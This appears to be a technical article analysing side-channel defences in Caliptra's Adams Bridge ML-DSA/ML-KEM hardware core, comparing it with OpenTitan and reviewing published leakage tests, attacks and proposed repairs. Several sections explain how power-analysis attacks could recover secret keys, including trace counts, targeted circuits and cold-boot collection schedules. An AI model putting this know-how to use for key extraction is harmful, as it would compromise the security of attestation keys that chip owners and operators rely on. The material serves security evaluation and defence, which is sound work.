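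The engine's main protection is that it decrypts only six AES blocks, four for the UDS and two for the field entropy, and these are the same at every boot. This gives an attacker little varied data for correlation analysis. The protection is weaker if all chips of a model share one obfuscation key, because an attacker can then collect different blocks encrypted under the same key from several chips. A separate key for each chip would limit the attacker to the blocks of one device.

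### What the number-theoretic transform does

Much of the computation in Adams Bridge is multiplying polynomials with 256 coefficients. Multiplying every coefficient of one by every coefficient of the other takes 65,536 multiplications. The number-theoretic transform (NTT) converts each polynomial into 256 other numbers, which the core multiplies in pairs, position by position. This pointwise multiplication takes only 256 multiplications, and an inverse transform converts the result back into a polynomial.

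A toy version works with two coefficients modulo 17, where x² counts as −1. It transforms a + bx into the pair (a + 4b, a − 4b). The constant 4 works because 4² = 16, which equals −1 modulo 17. To multiply 2 + 3x by 1 + 5x:

- 2 + 3x becomes (14, 7), and 1 + 5x becomes (4, 15).
- Pointwise multiplication gives (14 × 4, 7 × 15), which is (5, 3) modulo 17.
- The inverse transform turns (5, 3) into 4 + 13x.

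Ordinary multiplication gives 2 + 13x + 15x², which is also 4 + 13x because 15x² counts as −15.

A butterfly is the step that turns two numbers into a sum and a difference. A transform of 256 coefficients has eight layers of 128 butterflies each. Each transform unit in Adams Bridge has four butterfly circuits and completes two layers per pass, so a whole transform takes 312 clock cycles.

In ML-DSA signing, the core transforms the secret polynomials s and the challenge c, multiplies them pointwise, and transforms the product back. It then adds y to get the signature value z = y + c × s. The core makes a similar calculation with the public matrix A and y before the challenge is computed.

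### Which steps Adams Bridge masks

The multiplication of c by s is the most obvious target. Anyone can derive c from the signature, and c changes with each signature while s stays the same. Each product also involves only one secret number with about 8.4 million possible values, few enough for an attacker to try them all. Adams Bridge therefore masks the pointwise multiplication and the first layer of the inverse transform that follows it.

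| Step | Protection |
|---|---|
| Forward transforms | Shuffling |
| Pointwise multiplication | Masking |
| Inverse transform, first layer | Masking and shuffling |
| Inverse transform, remaining seven layers | Shuffling |
| Addition and subtraction | Shuffling |

CHIPS Alliance says it chose partial masking because masking a whole transform would take at least four times the area and add four times the delay, while shuffling adds neither. Saarinen counts partial masking among the trade-offs that weaken the core.

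To shuffle a layer, the core divides the work into 16 chunks of four steps. It starts with a random chunk and takes the others in order, wrapping around after the last. Within each chunk, it picks a random starting step and proceeds the same way. If it starts with chunk 5 and step 2, for example, it processes steps 2, 3, 0 and 1 of chunk 5 before moving to chunk 6.

CHIPS Alliance calculates 16 × 4¹⁶ = 2³⁶ possible orders, assuming a new random starting step for every chunk. *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post Quantum Cryptography Hardware*, an analysis of the source code, found only 64 orders per layer.

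Even a figure of 2³⁶ orders would overstate the protection, because an attacker targeting one butterfly doesn't need to know the whole order. That butterfly can happen at only 64 moments. If all 64 are equally likely, shuffling raises the number of traces needed by a factor of at most 64² = 4,096, or about 64 if the attacker sums the power over all of them. A completely random order would have about 2²⁹⁶ possibilities but give the same factors for a single butterfly.

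### Why key generation is unmasked

Key generation takes 15,600 cycles with or without the countermeasures, which indicates that it runs without masking. CHIPS Alliance gives no reason next to these figures. The most likely reason is that the seed determines both the secret polynomials and the matrix A, so correlation analysis has no changing input to use.

This is less reassuring in Caliptra than in a device that generates its key only once. An ML-DSA-87 private key is 4,896 bytes, too large for a 64-byte key vault slot, so Caliptra stores only the seed and has a combined command that regenerates the private key before each signature. *Adam's Bridge Side-Channel Protection*, a slide deck by Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut, two of the core's designers at Microsoft, describes this as a way to save vault memory. An attacker who can request signatures can therefore repeat the unmasked key generation.

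The secret coefficients are also easy to tell apart. They range from −2 to 2, but the core stores them modulo 8,380,417, so −1 becomes 8,380,416 and −2 becomes 8,380,415. In binary, these two numbers contain 10 and 22 ones, while 0, 1 and 2 contain at most one. Where the circuit handles the coefficients without masks, its power consumption can differ unusually widely between them. Shuffling hides the coefficients' order during the transform, but CHIPS Alliance describes no shuffling for the circuit that first draws them from the seed.

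### What the protection costs

CHIPS Alliance gives these figures for the ML-DSA part of Adams Bridge in version 2.0, in a 5-nanometre process:

| | Unprotected | Protected | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic area | 0.0146 mm² | 0.0921 mm² | 6.3 times |
| Total area with memory | 0.0366 mm² | 0.114 mm² | 3.1 times |
| Key generation | 15,600 cycles | 15,600 cycles | None |
| One signing attempt | 26,600 cycles | 36,700 cycles | 38% |
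| Verification | 18,800 cycles | 18,800 cycles | None |

The designers' sixfold increase in area applies only to the logic. Memory stays the same size, so the whole core grows about threefold. Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut give the signing overhead as 37%, probably because of rounding.

The core is fast even with the countermeasures. An average ML-DSA signature takes 0.37 milliseconds at 400 MHz, about a fifth of the time the designers give for ECDSA on Caliptra's ECC core. Signing sometimes takes many attempts, but 99.99% of signatures need at most 31, which take 2.8 milliseconds. *Adams Bridge Accelerator* (Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues, 2026) reports a signing time of 61 microseconds at 600 MHz, which matches a single attempt rather than an average signature.

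### The estimates of attack effort

The designers estimate that correlation analysis of one butterfly would take 2⁴⁶ guesses for ML-DSA and 2⁹⁶ for ML-KEM, according to the same source-code analysis that counted the shuffling orders. The ML-DSA estimate fits the structure of the transform, because a value that leaves the masked first layer depends on two secret 23-bit numbers, and an attacker who had to guess both at once would face 2⁴⁶ combinations. The ML-KEM estimate corresponds to eight 12-bit numbers. ML-KEM uses smaller numbers, but each of its products already mixes two secret ones, so the number of combinations grows faster.

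The attack would require far too much computation to be practical under the ML-KEM estimate, but it could be feasible under the ML-DSA estimate. With 10,000 traces, testing 2⁴⁶ guesses takes about 7 × 10¹⁷ elementary steps, which a cluster of graphics processors could perform. The attacker would have to repeat this for many butterflies and would need extra traces because of the shuffling.

Both estimates are also for an attacker who examines one butterfly at a time and has to guess its secret inputs completely. An attacker who combines partial information from many butterflies may need less effort.

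The estimates don't cover other parts of the calculation either. The numbers inside the inverse transform are large, but the final product c × s is small again. The challenge has 60 non-zero coefficients, each 1 or −1, and the secret coefficients are at most 2 in size, so every coefficient of the product lies between −120 and 120. When the core adds this product to y, an attacker has 241 possible values to consider for each coefficient instead of millions, and only shuffling protects the addition. The number of guesses needed therefore doesn't measure the security of the whole core. Bisheh-Niasar and colleagues report that the designers' own measurements showed no first-order leakage in up to a million traces, but those measurements concern the "critical datapaths".

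### Barrett reduction in version 2.1

After each multiplication, the core has to reduce the product modulo the scheme's prime, q. Version 2.0 used a shortcut that suits ML-DSA's prime, 8,380,417. Because this number equals 2²³ − 2¹³ + 1, the circuit can replace 2²³ with 2¹³ − 1. It splits the product into groups of bits, shifts them and adds them up, without further multiplication.

The shortcut takes few resources for ordinary numbers but is harder to apply to masked ones. When two shares add up to the product, carries from the addition affect the product's bits, so the circuit can't extract a group of bits from each share separately. The masked version had to convert the addition shares to XOR shares, do the reduction, and convert the result back. The same conversions make masked ML-DSA slow in software on OpenTitan.

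Version 2.1 uses Barrett reduction, which estimates how many times q fits into the product and subtracts that many multiples. CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge ML-KEM Hardware Specification* describes it for ML-KEM's prime, 3,329. The circuit stores the constant 5,039, which is 2²⁴ / 3,329 rounded down. To reduce 6,000,000:

- It multiplies by 5,039 and divides by 2²⁴, which is just a shift. The result, rounded down, is 1,802.
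- It subtracts 1,802 × 3,329 = 5,998,858 from 6,000,000, which leaves 1,142.
- If the result were 3,329 or more, it would subtract 3,329 once more.

Barrett reduction needs two extra multiplications, so it takes more computation for an unmasked number. But Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut say that using it eliminated the conversions between the two kinds of shares, which saved area and time. When shares add up modulo q, a circuit can reduce each one separately, and the results still add up to the right remainder.

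CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge Hardware Specification* for version 2.1 gives a total area of 0.1096 mm² for ML-DSA and ML-KEM together, slightly less than version 2.0 needed for ML-DSA alone. The countermeasures slow ML-KEM by 7% when it creates a shared key and by 10% when it recovers one. Chips built from version 2.0 keep the older circuit, so test results for one version do not automatically apply to the other.

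### Fixed hardware compared with OpenTitan's programmable core

Adams Bridge can run only ML-DSA and ML-KEM, while OpenTitan's OTBN runs whatever program the chip loads. The comparison below uses the new version of OTBN, which is not yet in production chips.

| | Adams Bridge | New OTBN |
|---|---|---|
| One signing attempt | 36,700 cycles | About 800,000 cycles |
| Average signature | 0.37 ms at 400 MHz | 31 ms at 100 MHz |
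| Verification | 0.05 ms at 400 MHz | 3 ms at 100 MHz |
| Logic for lattice schemes | About 521,000 gates | About 115,000 gates added to the existing processor |
| Memory | 57 KB | 48 KiB |

Adams Bridge needs about one-twentieth as many clock cycles for a signature as OpenTitan's program. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Adams Bridge leaves most of the inverse transform unmasked, while OpenTitan's program is meant to keep the private key and y in shares. Adams Bridge also takes up over four times as much logic as OpenTitan's additions, although the gate counts come from different sources, so they are only roughly comparable. OTBN handles elliptic curves and RSA with the same processor and memory, whereas Caliptra needs a separate ECC core.

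Adams Bridge's speed suits a data-center chip that may have to answer many attestation requests, and a tenth of a square millimetre is very little area on a processor. For secure boot alone, OTBN is fast enough.

The bigger difference is in fixing leaks found after fabrication. OpenTitan can distribute a new signing program that masks another step or reorders instructions, as long as the program fits into memory and the fault isn't in the hardware. Masking a second layer of the inverse transform in Caliptra requires a new chip.

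Firmware can still influence some of Caliptra's protection:

- **Randomness for signing.** Firmware can supply a random rnd instead of zeros.
- **Randomness for masks.** The ECC core derives its random values from an input that firmware must change for every operation, and Adams Bridge takes a 512-bit random input for the same purpose. If firmware repeated an input, it would weaken the countermeasures.
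- **Clearing.** Firmware must tell Adams Bridge to clear its registers and memory after every operation, including failed ones. In version 2.0 this takes 1,408 cycles.

But the ROM code, not the firmware, runs the cores when they use the IDevID and LDevID private keys, so a mistake in how that code handles random inputs would be as permanent as a flaw in the circuit.

Programmability also creates a security risk. A carelessly written OTBN program can combine two shares, so each new version needs another leakage check. Adams Bridge always runs the same steps, so a thorough test of a chip design remains useful for as long as the design is in use. A buyer may not be able to tell from the version number which protections are present, though, because CHIPS Alliance says work is under way to let chip makers enable or disable masking and shuffling when they synthesize the core.

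### Blocks that Caliptra takes from OpenTitan

Caliptra reuses four of OpenTitan's blocks and adapts them to its own internal bus:

| Block | Changes in Caliptra |
|---|---|
| AES core | Can load keys from the key vault; can swap the byte order of data |
| SHA-3 core | Derived from OpenTitan's KMAC core |
| CSRNG, the random-number generator | Only software can request numbers; OpenTitan's direct hardware connections are not supported |
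| Entropy source | Takes its noise from an external source that the chip maker supplies |

The last two blocks make up Caliptra's optional internal random source. A chip maker that leaves them out has to supply a random number generator elsewhere in the chip, and that generator's design may not be public.

The description of the SHA-3 core still mentions OpenTitan's 800 masked AND gates and lists speeds with and without masking. Caliptra has no side-channel requirement for this core, so the description is weak evidence that a given chip uses those gates.

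Caliptra uses OpenTitan's masked AES core, so it benefits from years of work on that masking, and a flaw in the core would probably affect both projects. But Caliptra derives its identity keys with its own HMAC core and uses them in its own ECC core and Adams Bridge. None of these circuits come from OpenTitan, so leakage tests on OpenTitan chips provide little evidence of how well the keys are protected.

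## Attacks and leakage tests on Caliptra's post-quantum core

Nobody has published an attack that recovers a complete key from Adams Bridge with its countermeasures switched on. Iskander and Kirah (2026) reviewed the literature in *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* and had found none by September 2026. The public evidence consists of one attack on an early version without countermeasures and several apparently contradictory leakage tests on protected versions.

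Merve Karabulut and Azarderakhsh (2025) carried out the attack at Florida Atlantic University and described it in *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA*. Emre Karabulut, who helped design the core at Microsoft, is a different person.

| Study | Version of the core | Target | Traces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karabulut and Azarderakhsh | October 2024, no countermeasures, on an FPGA | Multiplication of the challenge by the private key | 10,000 | Recovered secret coefficients |
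| Saarinen | Release 1.0 (May 2025), protected, simulated | Whole signing operation | 11,000 | t-values up to 185.5 |
| Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut | Newer protected code with ML-KEM, on an FPGA | Pointwise multiplication and inverse transform | 1 million | t-values within 4.5 |
| Iskander and Kirah | Protected code with ML-KEM, simulated | Inverse transform | 20,000 | t-values up to 29.5 |

The core has its own release numbers. Its release 1.0 belongs to the Caliptra 2 generation, since Caliptra 1.0 had no post-quantum core.

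### How 10,000 traces revealed secret coefficients

Karabulut and Azarderakhsh loaded the 2024 source code onto an FPGA board made for side-channel experiments and recorded its power draw while it signed messages. The code had neither masking nor shuffling, and its documentation did not claim side-channel resistance. They targeted the step that multiplies the challenge c by the secret polynomials s.

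The core transforms the challenge and secret polynomials, then multiplies them number by number. Each product of two 23-bit numbers has up to 46 bits, and the core stores it in a register before reducing it modulo 8,380,417. An attacker who knows the number from the challenge can calculate the product for every possible secret number and predict how many register bits will flip. Testing all of the roughly 8.4 million candidates against 10,000 traces takes about 84 billion predictions, which is feasible on an ordinary computer.

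An attacker can't identify the secret number from the product register alone. Doubling the secret number doubles the product, which in binary only shifts the bits one place to the left. If the challenge number is 5, the guesses 3 and 6 give the products 15 and 30, which are 1111 and 11110 in binary. Both contain four ones. The predicted power is the same for both guesses on every challenge, so more traces would not separate them.

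Karabulut and Azarderakhsh therefore also used the registers of the next stage, where the reduction circuit splits the product into groups of bits and adds them. Reduction can change how many ones a number has in binary. For example, 15 and 30 both have four ones, but modulo 17, 15 stays the same while 30 becomes 13 (1101), which has three. The real registers hold partial sums instead of the final remainder, but those also differ between the two guesses.

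Zeroization, which clears registers so that no secrets remain in them, made the attack easier. When a register starts at zero, the number of bits that flip is the number of ones in the new value. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh say this halves the attacker's table of guesses, which seems to understate the benefit. If the register had held a product involving another unknown secret number, the attacker would have had to guess both numbers together, increasing the candidates from 2²³ to 2⁴⁶.

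In version 2.1, CHIPS Alliance still requires firmware to clear the core after every operation, setting its registers to zero. This does little harm in a masked register, because the change from zero to a random share leaks information about that share only. In the unmasked steps, a known starting value still helps the attacker. Filling the registers with random data instead, as OpenTitan's AES core does, would remove that advantage.

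The paper's abstract says that an attacker can extract the secret keys, but the experiment recovered only some of the coefficients. The reported 99.99% success rate appears to be the confidence level of the correlation, not the share of coefficients recovered correctly. An attacker could probably have recovered the full key, because the same traces cover all 1,792 coefficients of s and each recovered coefficient gives the register's starting value for the next one. With s, the attacker can calculate y from any signature, and then the rest of the private key.

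Two earlier attacks of this kind on academic hardware for the same signature scheme needed 66,000 and 70,000 traces. The attack on Adams Bridge needed fewer, which suggests that its reduction circuit and cleared registers leaked unusually clearly, although the boards and measurement set-ups also differed. The result doesn't apply to later releases, which mask this multiplication.

### Would randomized signing have stopped the attack?

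ML-DSA signing is deterministic if the firmware supplies zeros for the input rnd and randomized if it supplies fresh random data. The random data changes y, and therefore the challenge c, with each signature. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh write that the core used deterministic signing and that randomized signing would have made their attack much less effective because the attacker could not have predicted c.

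This is probably wrong, because the attacker doesn't need to predict the challenge c. Correlation analysis works with any varying input that the attacker eventually learns. Every ML-DSA signature contains a hash from which anyone can derive c, since the verifier needs it too. The attacker can therefore record the trace first and calculate c from the signature afterwards.

Saarinen puts the chance of success at 26% per signing attempt. A signature includes only the challenge from the successful attempt, so the challenges from failed attempts stay secret, but this is equally true of deterministic signing. The separate attempts are also visible in Karabulut and Azarderakhsh's recordings, so an attacker could find the last one and ignore the others.

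The failed attempts matter more if the attack relies on cleared registers. Caliptra clears the core between signing operations, not between attempts, so the attacker knows both the starting value and the challenge only when the first attempt succeeds. Collecting 10,000 traces with both values known would take about 38,000 signatures.

Randomized signing can help the attacker when a key signs the same message repeatedly. Deterministic signing would repeat the same challenge, leaving correlation analysis no varying input to use, while randomized signing supplies a new, public challenge each time. Randomized signing is still the better choice for most keys, because it makes the secret value K less useful to a thief and hinders attacks that compare a faulty signature with a correct one, but it does not replace masking the multiplication.

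### Ten thousand cold boots

Some of Caliptra's keys sign only once per cold boot, so an attacker needs 10,000 boots to collect 10,000 traces. If each boot takes 10 seconds, that is about 28 hours, and a switched power supply could repeat the boots unattended. The attacker could cut the power as soon as Caliptra has signed and delivered the certificate, without waiting for the server to finish starting.

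The table extends this to other numbers of traces. The two shuffling rows are for a hypothetical step that leaks as strongly as the unprotected multiplication did and is protected only by shuffling.

| Traces | Reason for this number | Time at 10 seconds per boot |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Attack on the unprotected core | 28 hours |
| 38,000 | The same, if only signatures that succeed at the first attempt are usable | 4.5 days |
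| 640,000 | Shuffling, if the attacker sums the power over all 64 positions | 74 days |
| 1 million | Size of the designers' leakage test | 116 days |
| 41 million | Shuffling at its most effective | 13 years |

These times are practical for an attacker who owns the chip, but most are too long for someone with brief access to a server. A real processor would also be noisier than an FPGA that runs only the core.

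Between boots, the private key has to stay the same while the challenge changes. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh suggest loading different firmware each time so that Caliptra signs different certificates. This works only if the signing key doesn't itself depend on the firmware that changes, so the keys in Caliptra's chain differ in how exposed they are:

- **IDevID** signs the LDevID certificate. Its contents stay the same unless the owner adds field entropy, which is possible only twice. With deterministic signing, an attacker would therefore see at most three different challenges over the life of the chip. With randomized signing, every boot would provide a new one.
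- **LDevID** signs a certificate that depends on the first mutable code (FMC), its settings and the firmware-signing keys. The attacker would need thousands of combinations that the chip accepts, and the chip maker has to sign the firmware. An attacker who owns the chip might manage with one firmware version by changing the owner's signing key, if the chip accepts a new one at each boot.
- **The FMC alias key** changes with the FMC, so the attacker would have to keep the FMC and vary the runtime firmware.
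- **Leaf keys** sign a fresh random number on request and need no reboots. Ten thousand ML-DSA signatures, including the key regeneration before each one, would occupy the core for about four seconds at 400 MHz. The oscilloscope would be the bottleneck.

For IDevID, the ROM code's choice between the two kinds of signing therefore has the opposite effect to the one Karabulut and Azarderakhsh describe. Deterministic signing would deny an attacker varying inputs for the chip's permanent key, but it would give weaker protection against someone who learns K.

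### Why one test found 185 and another stayed below 4.5

Saarinen simulated the protected release 1.0 and counted how many register bits changed in each clock cycle. One group of simulated signatures used the same secret polynomials every time, and the other used new ones for each signature. Each signature took about a minute to simulate. The method has no measurement noise, so it needs far fewer traces than physical measurements do, and it identifies the circuit behind each peak.

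| Clock cycle | t-value | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,783 | +185.5 | Unpacking of the secret polynomials |
| 6,456 | −54.2 | Adder in a masked butterfly |
| 7,118 | +63.7 | Conversion between kinds of shares in a masked butterfly |
| 11,042 | +80.9 | Adder in the pointwise multiplier |

The largest value comes from a step before the transforms, when the core unpacks the private key from its compact format without masking. The power draw in that cycle therefore depends directly on the key.

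Saarinen cautions that "leakage alone does not imply efficient key recovery". As in key generation, there is no changing input for correlation analysis to use. An attacker could average many recordings to remove the noise, but the result would still combine the effects of many bits changing at once. Saarinen suggests that the core's speed and wide data paths may protect it in practice. An attacker who had practised on a chip with known keys would have a better chance of separating the effects of those bits, but nobody has published such an attack on this core.

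Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut recorded the voltage across a resistor in the power supply of an FPGA running at 10 MHz. They compared fixed inputs with random ones using a million traces. Their four plots cover pointwise multiplication and the inverse transform, each for ML-DSA and ML-KEM, and no t-value exceeds 4.5. They show no plots for the unpacking of the key, the forward transforms or the addition of y, although they present the results as proof that the core is secure.

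Both results can be correct, because Saarinen's largest peak comes from a step that the designers neither masked nor included in their plots. The later paper by Bisheh-Niasar and colleagues fits this reading, since it limits the claim to "critical datapaths".

Noise is a less convincing explanation for the difference. If the noise on a real board were 100 times as large as the variation in Saarinen's simulation, the peak t-value of 185 would fall below 2 with 11,000 traces. But a t-value grows with the square root of the number of traces, so a million traces would raise it to about 18. The noise would have to be roughly 400 times as large as the simulated variation to hide the peak in a million-trace test.

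The peaks inside the masked circuits are harder to reconcile with the designers' results. Saarinen suspects bugs in these circuits, but the two butterfly peaks, at cycles 6,456 and 7,118, may have a less serious cause. After unpacking the private key, the core transforms its 23 polynomials, which takes about 7,200 cycles at 312 cycles each. Both peaks would fall within that period, when the core is processing the key without masks anyway.

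That doesn't explain the peak in the pointwise multiplier, which the core is supposed to mask. The designers must have tested code newer than release 1.0, because their plots include ML-KEM, which that release did not support. They may have removed a flaw by then, or the fixed input they chose may not have exposed it. Measuring release 1.0 with Saarinen's two groups of keys would help settle the question.

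The passing result for the inverse transform also needs explaining, because seven of its eight ML-DSA layers are unmasked. In a passage that Iskander and Kirah quote, the designers write that "leakage naturally emerges in the unmasked layers". The designers' plot may cover only the masked layer, or shuffling and noise may have kept the remaining leakage below the threshold. According to Iskander and Kirah, the designers enabled both masking and shuffling and did not report separate results for the unmasked cycles.

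### A failed test of the inverse transform

Iskander and Kirah simulated the inverse transform with 10,000 fixed and 10,000 random inputs and examined the first 345 of its 595 clock cycles, when the core performs the masked layer. The t-values reached 13.2 for the butterfly registers, 7.8 for memory reads and 29.5 for memory writes. Registers that hold only addresses or control signals passed the test, as expected.

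The 345 cycles include both the masked first layer and the unmasked second layer. All the leakage could come from the second layer, so it doesn't prove that the masking is broken.

These figures are from the third version of the paper, which withdraws many claims from the first two. The earlier versions reported that the butterfly registers passed, but the test inputs were faulty and half the coefficients were always zero. The third version also withdraws two scenarios for recovering ML-DSA keys. Iskander and Kirah do not claim to have recovered a key, and they have not recalculated all their security estimates with the corrected inputs.

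### How much the shuffling adds

The core chooses among 64 possible orders for each layer, which gives 6 bits of randomness. These orders differ only in their starting point, so an attacker who can identify it from the trace knows the position of every butterfly. In a completely random order, locating one butterfly would reveal little about the others.

Iskander and Kirah calculated how much this matters if the power draw depends slightly on the position in the sequence, for instance because different memory addresses use different amounts of power:

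| Clue about position | Extra traces with Adams Bridge's shuffling | Extra traces with a completely random order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 times | 4,096 times |
| Moderate | 7.3 times | 4,096 times |
| Strong | 1.25 times | 4,096 times |

Nobody has measured the strength of this clue in Adams Bridge. The "moderate" case is extrapolated from studies of shuffled AES, so the table shows how fragile the protection could be but doesn't measure its weakness on a real chip.

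The designers also argue that the number of possible shuffling orders multiplies across layers. Seven unmasked layers with 64 orders each would give 64⁷, or 2⁴², combinations, on top of the 2⁴⁶ guesses for one butterfly. Iskander and Kirah reply that an attacker can attack the layers one at a time, which takes 7 × 64 = 448 trials.

Their argument relies on belief propagation, a method that combines uncertain information from the whole transform. Partial information about one number in a butterfly also narrows the possible values of the numbers connected to it. An attacker using this method never has to guess both inputs of a butterfly outright, so the designers' figure of 2⁴⁶ is a poor measure of the attack's difficulty.

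The exact form of the attack is still impractical against ML-DSA. A single message between two neighbouring numbers takes about 7 × 10¹³ steps, because the calculation covers every pair of 23-bit values. Iskander and Kirah put the total at about 2⁷⁰ steps. They stress that the smaller number of shuffling trials does not reduce the attacker's total work. An approximate version might be faster, but they have not shown that one works.

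ML-KEM is more vulnerable to this method because its numbers have only 12 bits. Iskander and Kirah simulated a full ML-KEM inverse transform and recovered all 256 coefficients once the signal-to-noise ratio multiplied by the number of traces reached 3,000. In their simulation of the core, the butterfly registers had a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.0027, so the attack would need about 1.1 million traces.

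That number is only a rough guide. It combines an idealised noise model with a signal-to-noise ratio from the ML-DSA transform, measured with the faulty inputs. It also assumes an attacker who knows exactly how each value affects the power draw and can make the core repeat the same calculation. But the experiment undermines the designers' estimate of 2⁹⁶ guesses, since the simulated attack succeeded with far fewer.

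For ML-DSA, y may be an easier target than s. Bashiri, Geuenich and Mittmann of Germany's BSI report in *Exploiting noisy single-bit leakage in ML-DSA* (2026) that very noisy information about a single bit of y, collected over many signatures, can be enough to recover the key. Their result concerns ML-DSA in general, not this core, but Adams Bridge protects the addition of y only by shuffling. The number of signatures an attacker would need depends on how much the core leaks about y, which no published test has measured.

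### Attacks that combine the two shares

The designers' test measures leakage at one point in time, so it can't rule out attacks that combine the leakage of both shares. *ML-DSA-87* (2025), a work-in-progress draft, tried such attacks in simulation. It models only the pointwise multiplication, first without masking and then with two shares.

| Simulated circuit | Attack | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | Ordinary correlation analysis | 6 |
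| Two shares | Correlation analysis on combined points | About 10,000 |
| Two shares | Comparison with profiles from practice traces | 50, with the right key among the ten best guesses |

Masking increased the number of traces needed for correlation analysis by a factor of more than 1,000 in a nearly noise-free simulation. The increase should be much larger on a real chip. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh needed 10,000 traces to attack an unmasked multiplication on an FPGA, about 1,700 times as many as the 6 needed in the simulation. Noise raises the trace count for a two-share attack by roughly the square of that factor, so the 10,000 traces needed against the masked multiplication in simulation would become tens of billions.

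This estimate is crude because the two circuits differ and the scaling rule holds only when noise dominates, but it suggests that combining shares is not the easiest way to attack the core while other steps are unmasked. The attack with practice traces is more worrying because it needed 50 traces in simulation, which leaves more room for noise to raise that number before the attack becomes impractical. The public source code also makes it easier to prepare the profiles this attack uses.

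### Checking the masked circuits wire by wire

In *Structural Dependency Analysis for Masked NTT Hardware*, Iskander and Kirah (2026) examined the circuit instead of its power draw. They looked for wires that depend on both shares of a secret and so might reveal it.

Their most detailed result concerns the circuit that performs Barrett reduction for ML-KEM. The circuit has 5,543 logic cells, and the first check flagged 363 wires. Further checks proved 198 of them safe and left 165 as candidates for leakage. Two independent solvers gave the same result for every wire.

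The count of 165 flagged wires is an upper limit on the number of vulnerable wires. Suppose a wire equals a random mask bit when the secret is 0 and the opposite when the secret is 1. The wire is then 1 half the time for either secret, so its average power does not depend on the secret. The check still flags it, because for any given mask bit the wire's value changes with the secret. Iskander and Kirah do not claim that anyone could exploit the flagged wires.

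The method ignores glitches, so its proof that the 198 wires are safe applies only after the signals have settled. On a small butterfly circuit, Alma, the tool that CHIPS Alliance used for the AES core, flagged 12 cells when it took glitches into account. Iskander and Kirah had proved three of those cells safe under their own definition, but their method could not decide the other nine. The two full-size ML-DSA butterflies were too large to analyse within five hours, so the circuits where Saarinen found two of his peaks remain unchecked.

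In passages from their 2026 paper quoted by Iskander and Kirah, the designers respond to this kind of criticism. They write that they "do not claim formal provability of the masking design", and they call the conclusions of structural tools "overly pessimistic" and inconsistent with how the hardware actually leaks. That is a fair objection to treating every flagged wire as a leak, but the core still has no formal proof, and the published measurements cover only part of it. The evidence is better for the tag computation in OpenTitan's shared AES core, where a formal check supports the measurements.

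### Proposed repairs

The designers have already made the most important fix by masking the multiplication that Karabulut and Azarderakhsh attacked. The masking adds substantial overhead, and several newer proposals would reduce that overhead or extend the masking to more steps.

*Drop-In Masked Modular Reduction for ML-DSA* (Karabulut and Azarderakhsh, 2026) proposes a circuit for reducing masked products. The paper reports that the circuit is 12.1 times as fast as Caliptra's masked reduction and uses 86.7% fewer FPGA logic elements and 94.5% fewer registers. It also reports no first-order leakage in more than a million traces.

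These savings apply to the reduction circuit, not the whole core. The comparison may be with the version 2.0 circuit. If so, the advantage over version 2.1's Barrett reduction could be smaller. The new circuit would not by itself protect any additional step.

More efficient reduction could still make it practical to mask more of the transform. The transform's other operations are additions, subtractions and multiplications by public constants. The core could perform these on each share separately, which would roughly double the work. The designers' estimate that full masking would quadruple the area may therefore be too high for the newer design, although nobody has published a new figure.

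Masking only some additional layers would help less, because it would delay the attack without preventing it. In Iskander and Kirah's ML-KEM simulation, masking three consecutive middle layers raised the number of traces needed for full recovery from about 1.1 million to 7.4 million at the same signal-to-noise ratio. They put the overhead at 43%.

The case for security would be stronger for a fully masked design with fresh random masks between its stages. In *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal*, Iskander and Kirah (2026) proved a limit for such designs that holds for any number of stages. For ML-DSA, at most about 2 in 8,380,417 possible masks are consistent with any given secret and observed output. They interpret this to mean that a single observation lowers uncertainty about the output by at most one bit. Adams Bridge has unmasked stages, so it doesn't meet the proof's conditions. Iskander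 and Kirah say explicitly that this is a weaker claim than calling the core insecure.

None of these proposals masks the unpacking of the private key, which produced the largest leak in Saarinen's test. Saarinen recommends masking the whole algorithm instead of patching an unprotected design. His WrapQ method keeps lattice keys in shares while a chip loads and stores them. Caliptra's core would also have to generate the key in shares, because it recreates the private key from a seed before each signature.

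The designers have announced more limited plans. According to Iskander and Kirah, the designers wrote in a 2026 paper that they intend to extend masking to the Barrett reduction circuit.

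## How the open designs are reviewed

Anyone can read the source code of Caliptra and OpenTitan. People who call the projects "open" may also mean that outsiders can take part in design decisions or repeat the designers' tests, or that reviewers publish what they find, including flaws. So far, neither project fully offers any of these three.

| | Caliptra | OpenTitan |
|---|---|---|
| Readable source | Yes, for hardware, ROM code and firmware | Yes, for hardware, ROM code, firmware and cryptography library |
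| Open decisions | Partly: open meetings, but a few companies vote | Partly: open proposals, but a few companies vote |
| Reproducible tests | Mostly functional tests, few leakage tests | Most side-channel tests, some fault tests |
| Published findings | A full firmware review and some leakage plots | Little detail from tests on finished chips |

Outsiders can read what reviewers found in Caliptra but would struggle to repeat a leakage measurement on it. The tools for OpenTitan are public, but the most important results are not.

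### Who decides

Anyone who signs a licence agreement can contribute code to Caliptra, and anyone can attend its meetings. A technical committee settles major issues by a three-quarters vote. According to CHIPS Alliance, the committee is made up of the founding companies, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. If each has one vote, a decision needs three of them, so any two companies can block it.

The project's charter is less restrictive. According to CHIPS Alliance, other member organisations that sign its agreements may nominate people to the committee. An organisation whose nominee is accepted should have three employees on the committee, one for hardware code, one for firmware and one for voting. Individual volunteers can join based on the technical quality of their contributions if two-thirds of the voting members approve.

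The committee also controls the Caliptra trademark. The code's licence lets chip makers use and change the design freely, but a product must complete a trademark audit before its maker can claim to use Caliptra, according to *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*, an announcement from Keysight, which offers such audits. The committee could use this audit to require leakage tests on finished chips, which it cannot do through the licence alone.

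OpenTitan's steering committee oversees the project and agrees the technical roadmap, subject to the discretion of lowRISC's board under the project's *Technical Charter*. Its technical committee votes to approve, reject, postpone or revise written proposals, which OpenTitan expects for any major new code, such as a new hardware block. The technical committee has two members from lowRISC, two from the chip manufacturer Nuvoton and one from Google, according to OpenTitan. Giesecke+Devrient has a seat but has not filled it.

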